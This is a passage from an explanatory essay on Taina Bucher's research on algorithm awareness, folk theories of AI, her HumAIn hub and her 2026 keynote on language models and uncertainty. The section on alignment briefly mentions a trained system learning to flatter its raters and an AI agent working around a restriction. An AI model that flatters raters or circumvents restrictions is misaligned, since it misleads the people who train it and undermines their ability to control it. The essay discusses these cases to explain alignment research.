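Eighty percent of the unaware lived outside urban areas, a higher share than among Norwegians in general, while the affirmative and the critical were more likely to live in urban areas. These two types both report knowing something about algorithms but disagree about them, so awareness does not lead people to a single opinion. In *To Be or Not to Be Algorithm Aware*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Grant (2021) highlights the related finding that people with more awareness held more distinctly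 positive or negative views of recommendations.

The typology is weaker evidence of demographic differences than the simple percentages are. Gran and colleagues included age, gender, education and place of residence in forming the five clusters, so the method was bound to sort people partly by those characteristics.

### Reported awareness and actual knowledge

Gran and colleagues call awareness of algorithms a "meta-skill", meaning one that can improve a person's other digital skills. They argue that people who lack it may mistake their own feed for the news as a whole or not know how to change what they see. They therefore see a new digital divide, on top of the older ones in internet access and computer skills.

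But the survey measured how much people said they knew. Gran and colleagues acknowledge that confident respondents may overstate their knowledge and that men may do so more than women, which would exaggerate the gender gap. They also used the word "algorithm" to find out whether people recognized it, so they may have missed people who understood algorithms without knowing the word. Kayla, for example, suspected that the algorithm worked from the data Facebook tracked about her, but she could easily have ticked "low awareness".

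Testing specific beliefs is one way around the problem. Zarouali, Helberger and de Vreese, in *Investigating Algorithmic Misconceptions in a Media Context*, surveyed 2,106 people in the Netherlands about mistaken ideas of how algorithms work and what they can do. People who feel well informed can still do badly on such questions. The main reason for calling awareness a meta-skill is the claim that it improves people's online lives, which the Norwegian survey also did not test.

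Bucher's interviews show how a person who sees a strange advertisement comes to a theory about Facebook, and what the person then does about it. The Norwegian survey has no information about those steps, but it found that most Norwegians over 50 reported no awareness of algorithms. Bucher's interviews could not have shown this, because only one of her 25 participants lived in Norway and the oldest whose age she recorded was 64.

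Cotter and Reisdorf argue in *Algorithmic Knowledge Gaps* (2020) that people learn much of what they know about algorithms by using platforms, where they pick up clues about how the software works. Bucher's participants learned this way. If Cotter and Reisdorf are right, part of the Norwegian gap may exist because some people use platforms less and so have fewer chances to notice anything odd.

### From Facebook to generative AI

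Other scholars have since applied the algorithmic imaginary to AI systems that generate text. For *ChatGPT in the public eye*, Cohen, Khavkin and colleagues (2024) collected 368,359 English-language tweets about ChatGPT from February to June 2023. They removed duplicates and tweets that nobody had reacted to, which left 178,416. They then used ChatGPT to identify the main topics and assign each tweet to one.

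Two of the five topics, "Concerns" (28 percent of the tweets) and "Ethics" (14 percent), were critical in tone. Tweets under "Ethics" repeated ideas that scholars had long applied to algorithms, such as bias, transparency and accountability. Academics and media commentators wrote many of the most popular tweets in this group. Under "Concerns", people wrote about problems specific to a system that produces text, including invented citations and banal prose. Cohen and colleagues argue that people met ChatGPT with ideas they already had about AI and developed new ones as they saw what it could do.

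The 42 percent total overstates how hostile the discussion was, because only about half of the tweets under "Concerns" and 42 percent of those under "Ethics" were negative, or about a fifth of all the tweets analysed. The choice of search terms matters, as it did in Bucher's study, because Cohen and colleagues searched for ChatGPT together with words such as "great", "fake" and "dangerous". They did not check whether the people tweeting had used ChatGPT. They suggest following up with interviews, as Bucher did.

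Her feedback claim is easier to defend for ChatGPT in one respect. Cohen and colleagues note that OpenAI has said it refines ChatGPT's answers with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers help to train it. But a complaint on Twitter isn't part of that process, so it would affect the model only if someone at OpenAI acted on it or if the tweet ended up in later training data. Cohen and colleagues did not look for such effects.

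Bucher is now a member of a project that combines surveys with qualitative research. Brita Ytre-Arne leads it at Bergen, and the Research Council of Norway funds it. According to the University of Bergen's *IMAGINE*, the four-year project studies the folk theories that Norwegians form about AI in the media, and what these mean for trust and people's sense of living in a shared reality. The researchers plan case studies of digital platforms and news production, plus a third whose subject they have left open. The university's *Awarded millions from RCN to map perceptions of artificial intelligence* adds that the survey will use the Norwegian Citizen Panel. It also describes a pilot project in which researchers interview young people about how they judge whether content on platforms such as TikTok and Instagram is authentic.

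Brita Ytre-Arne's University of Bergen staff page lists an early publication on that subject, *The feeling of AI* (2025), a qualitative study by Mehri Agai and Ytre-Arne of how young people evaluate the authenticity of online media content. In February 2026 Marianne Borchgrevink-Brækhus, a postdoctoral fellow on IMAGINE, received NOK 796,000 from the Norwegian Media Authority to study why Norwegians are generally sceptical of AI in news production, according to the University of Bergen's *New project on AI and news use* (2026). Bucher's newsroom interviews covered the producers' side of that question almost a decade earlier.

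## Essays and lectures: her views on AI

### The case for ambivalence

Before Bucher wrote about generative AI, she wrote about how scholars criticize technology. Her commentary *Bad Guys and Bag Ladies*, about polemics and ambivalence, appeared in *Social Media + Society* in 2019. She explained her case for ambivalence in her interview with DigiLabour.

Bucher uses "ambivalence" to mean holding on to two things that are both true when most people want to choose between them, rather than indecision or indifference. Her interest in it goes back to her master's degree in 2006 and 2007, when books about the internet seemed to her to take one side or the other. Some writers expected blogs and social media to make societies more democratic, while others expected the internet to hurt children and destroy people's ability to read books. She later saw the same split in research on social media.

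Journalists then began calling her to ask whether algorithms were good or bad, though she said the question was more often "how bad on a scale of bad". The more they called, the more she distrusted criticism produced on demand, because a negative verdict is easy to give. An ambivalent position often takes more work, since the writer has to live with a tension that may never be resolved. Bucher also hopes that ambivalence will lead to stories that other people overlook because there is no hero or villain.

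The approach worked well in her account of Facebook's Trending dispute, where she took neither side and gave a fuller explanation than either had. But extra work does not make a conclusion more accurate, and some questions need a verdict. If a public agency's software wrongly flags people for benefit fraud, those people need someone to say so plainly. A person can be ambivalent about algorithms in general and still judge one of them harshly, so the journalists might have got better answers by asking about one system at a time.

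### Two articles on machine learning

The University of Oslo lists two later articles by Bucher on machine learning and AI, both in *Media, Culture & Society*. One is *Nothing to disconnect from? Being singular plural in the age of machine learning* (2020). *Being Singular Plural* is also the title of a book by the French philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy, who argued that nobody exists as a separate individual before entering into relations with others.

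Bucher told DigiLabour about a closely related problem in connection with a Copenhagen research project on privacy that she had already left. A music service bases its recommendations partly on what a listener has played and partly on what others with similar habits have played. Bucher asked at what point her own preferences came into it, and where the boundary lay between her and the others.

Suppose Kari deletes her account with such a service. The company keeps what its software has learned from thousands of people with similar taste, so if she signs up again and plays three songs, the software can make a good guess at a fourth she would like. Leaving still matters, because the company can no longer track what she plays from day to day, but she has only partly disconnected.

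*Facing AI* (2022) is about facial recognition. A typical system converts the image of a face into a list of numbers and compares it with stored lists to find a match. Bucher coined the term "fAIce communication", and in the subtitle she calls it the "modus operandi" of these systems. Treating facial recognition as communication brings it into media studies. It also points to a difference from the Facebook research, since people choose what to post on Facebook but have their faces with them wherever they go.

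### *Beyond the hype*

*Beyond the hype* (2025), a four-page essay in the *Journal of Communication*, reviews three recent books on algorithms and culture. Bucher begins by suggesting that the word "algorithm" might seem like a relic now that everyone says "AI", though she admits this is an exaggeration. She often speaks in Norway about AI's effects on society and culture, and in those discussions she keeps hearing that the technology is radically new and that politicians urgently need to intervene.

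Bucher grants that generative AI is new in one way, which is that easy-to-use tools such as ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney let ordinary people work with AI directly. But AI, she writes, "is still fundamentally driven by algorithms". She is alarmed to hear students, journalists and policymakers talk as if the terms algorithm, data and computation had never existed. She thinks they are jumping to the next umbrella term and disregarding decades of research that could put the excitement in perspective. She uses the three books to bring some of that research back into the discussion.

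Ranked feeds and language models both rely on machine learning. This is a more informative link than the fact that algorithms drive AI, because under Bucher's broad definition algorithms also drive pocket calculators. Feed-ranking software learns from what people have clicked on, and a language model from what they have written. In both cases a company decides which data to collect and which results to reward, and scholars in critical algorithm studies have long examined such decisions.

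In *Research on and through generative AI?*, Pronzato and Risi (2025) approvingly quote Bucher's warning about umbrella terms. They also roughly follow her recommendation by applying older research tools to the new systems. One of these tools is Stuart Hall's 1970s model of television audiences, in which viewers may accept, negotiate with or oppose the meaning that a programme's makers prefer. Pronzato and Risi suggest studying whether people respond to the values built into ChatGPT in the same three ways. Bucher had already compared Hall's model with her own work on the algorithmic imaginary, telling DigiLabour that the main difference is that users' actions now feed back into the product.

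But Pronzato and Risi also draw a distinction between digital platforms and generative AI that Bucher's argument could obscure. Social media and streaming services recommend things that already exist, whereas generative systems produce new content in response to what a user types, through an interface that can seem human. They conclude that the two are different objects of study, although researchers in both fields worry about bias and transparency.

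Because of this difference, some of AI's risks are less familiar than others. A feed can bury a true report about someone, while a chatbot can invent a false one and cite a source that doesn't exist. AI systems that run code or send messages for a user can also do damage that a list of posts could not. Bucher's tradition is a good guide to bias and hidden selection but helps less with these other problems. AI can bring new risks even though it builds on earlier technology, and her argument for remembering earlier research doesn't depend on all the risks being old.

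A problem can also be urgent without being new. A government could have good reason to act quickly on one that media scholars described fifteen years ago.

### HumAIn and stories about AI

Bucher wrote the essay as head of HumAIn, the Humanities Hub for the Reimagination of AI. HumAIn is one of four interdisciplinary initiatives funded by the University of Oslo's Faculty of Humanities for 2024 to 2028, according to the university's *Strategic research initiatives*. Another is about how people interact with machines that use large language models, and the other two are about the environment.

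The hub's members study the stories people tell about AI and the ones built into it. According to the University of Oslo's *About the hub*, their two research questions are what material assumptions and cultural imaginaries people have invested in these stories, and how the humanities can help to reimagine AI. The members plan to use textual and visual analysis, fieldwork and participatory research alongside "speculative and inventive methods". They also want to create new stories, some with the help of AI.

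The University of Oslo's 2024 advertisement *Postdoctoral Research Fellowship* describes the aim as an engagement with AI that "includes but goes beyond critique". This fits Bucher's earlier impatience with criticism on demand. Her co-principal investigator is Alexander Moltubakk Kempton, an associate professor in informatics. The advertisement describes three groups, called "collaboratories", that work on the textual, affective and speculative aspects of AI.

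The hub advertised a second postdoctoral post the same year, on "Narrative Cultures and Futures of AI". The University of Oslo's *Postdoctoral Research Fellowship "HumAIn"* lists suggested topics including science fiction, "posthuman folklore" and cultural approaches to AI from China, the Middle East and South Asia. Applicants could submit a creative work along with an academic article, and the university said it might prefer people who had published science fiction or other creative work about AI.

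Stories about AI matter to this research because people may act on them. Pronzato and Risi argue that these stories influence people's hopes and fears about AI and how they adopt it in daily life. They also distinguish Bucher's algorithmic imaginary, which concerns users' own experience, from Sheila Jasanoff's "sociotechnical imaginaries". Jasanoff, a science and technology scholar, uses the term for visions of a desirable future that a group shares and institutions help to sustain. With HumAIn, Bucher has moved closer to studying these shared visions.

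Other researchers had already catalogued many of the stories. Cave and Dihal (2019), cited by Pronzato and Risi, examined 300 works of fiction and speculative non-fiction about intelligent machines. They found hopes such as longer and easier lives, and fears such as obsolescence and loss of identity. Spillare and colleagues (2024) found that Italian newspapers were generally positive about generative AI but tended to describe it as either utopian or dystopian. HumAIn's more unusual contribution would be the new stories. Their effect will be hard to judge, since a good story may not change what anyone thinks or does about AI.

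### Cutting instead of repairing

The full title of Bucher's May 2026 keynote was *Anarchitectures of the digital: Unbuilding learning in an age of AI*. The abstract on the Networked Learning Conference's website outlines her argument but does not include the examples from digital culture that she planned to use.

"Anarchitecture" combines "anarchy" and "architecture". Bucher takes the word from Gordon Matta-Clark, an American artist with a degree in architecture who cut into buildings in the 1970s. For *Splitting* (1974), he sawed from top to bottom through an empty New Jersey house that was awaiting demolition and tilted one half back, letting light in through the gap. The cut exposed layers of floor and wall that are normally hidden.

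Bucher compares digital environments to buildings because both shape how people behave and which encounters are possible. She argues that when a digital system seems broken, people try to repair it by default: "fix the algorithm, align the AI, mitigate bias". But repairs leave the underlying structure in place. If the terms behind a system are not worth preserving, she suggests, cutting into it might reveal more about its social and political logic.

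Ben Grosser's Demetricator is a good example of such a cut, although Bucher doesn't mention it in the abstract. Removing the like counts may help Facebook users notice how much attention they had been paying to them, even though it doesn't fix Facebook itself.

One weakness of the comparison is that nobody lived in the house any more when Matta-Clark worked on *Splitting*, whereas people still use Facebook and ChatGPT, and some depend on them for their work. Interrupting a system causes problems for those people, so the method suits artists, teachers and researchers, who can try it with volunteers, better than it suits a government.

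### "Align the AI"

AI alignment, the second item on Bucher's list of repairs, is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers or users intend. It is difficult partly because developers have to train systems on measurable substitutes for what they want. A company that wants helpful answers may reward answers that people rate highly, and the system may then learn to flatter the raters. Alignment researchers look for better training methods and ways to detect such failures.

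Bucher's doubts about repair apply to part of alignment research. A system can do exactly what its makers intend even when their intentions are bad. If Facebook's managers wanted people to spend as much time as possible on the site, a feed that achieved this would be aligned with their aims. Better alignment in this sense would not help someone who objects to that aim. Some alignment researchers ask whose aims should count, which brings them closer to her concern.

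Alignment is still an awkward fit for a list of repairs. Much of the research concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so there is no existing structure to preserve. Cutting into an AI system also requires some alignment, because someone has to be able to interrupt it or switch it off. Unlike a house, an AI agent pursuing a goal might work around a restriction, and alignment researchers study how to prevent that.

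Bucher mentions alignment only in those three words. She takes no position in the abstract on catastrophic risk from AI, legislation or a pause in development, and her doubts about repair don't justify attributing one to her.

### Completion and uncertainty

Bucher calls large language models "architectures of completion", organized around next-token prediction "that pre-empts uncertainty". A token is a word or part of a word. In the first stage of training, the model gives every possible next token a probability at each point in an enormous amount of text. Software then adjusts the model to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. To write an answer, the system picks a token based on the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

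The prediction step does not remove uncertainty, because training favours a model that is as uncertain about the next word as the text warrants. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose a sentence continues with "yes" half the time and "no" the other half. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69 (using natural logarithms). A model that gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1 has a higher average, 1.20, because the penalty is so large whenever "no" comes up.

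Picking a token hides the uncertainty. The user sees one fluent sentence and none of the alternatives, which fits Bucher's phrase well. But that sentence can be "I don't know" or a question to the user. How often the model gives such responses depends heavily on later training, in which developers reward some kinds of answers over others. If raters prefer confident answers, the model will tend to sound confident, but developers can also reward it for expressing doubt.

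OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely after the first stage of training and less closely after the later stages. This supports Bucher's worry that uncertainty gets lost, but next-token prediction is not the main cause, because the loss came with later training that people at the company had designed. In the Trending dispute, Bucher also looked beyond the software to the people who set its rules.

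### The value of not knowing

Her argument about completion is also about the person using the model. In a letter of December 1817, the poet John Keats used "negative capability" for a quality he admired in Shakespeare, the ability to remain in "uncertainties, mysteries, doubts" without reaching impatiently for facts and reasons. Bucher suggests that thinking may demand precisely this ability.

A student who doesn't yet know what she thinks of a novel can ask a chatbot and have a finished paragraph in seconds. The paragraph may be good, and may even set out several interpretations, but she has skipped the time in which she would have had to form her own.

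This is plausible, but Bucher gives no evidence for it in the abstract, and much depends on how people use the tools. The same student could write a draft and ask the chatbot for objections, which would keep the question open for longer. An experiment could compare students who make their own notes first with students who start with the chatbot, by having both groups defend their interpretations without help. Not knowing also has little value in many situations. In medicine, which Keats himself had trained in, reaching after facts is usually right.

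Bucher proposes starting from the limits of AI systems, asking what they can't do and whether those limits mark "something worth protecting and building around". But the limits change, and if a skill deserves protection only because models lack it, that reason disappears once they acquire it. By late 2026, language models could do many things that had seemed out of reach three years earlier, including advanced mathematics and long programming tasks. A teacher who had built a course in 2023 around assignments that ChatGPT failed would have had to rebuild it since.

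Bucher's best reply may be that some limits do not depend on how capable a model is, though this is a reconstruction and she does not state it in the abstract. A model may write a better essay than a student, but it can't do the student's learning, just as a person can't get fit by sending a friend to the gym. On this view, the time a person spends on a question without an answer to hand deserves protection, and it remains as valuable even when better models make it easier to skip. The reply works well for education, where the point of an essay is usually what the student learns by writing it. It is weaker when people only need the result, as with a tax form or a translated manual.
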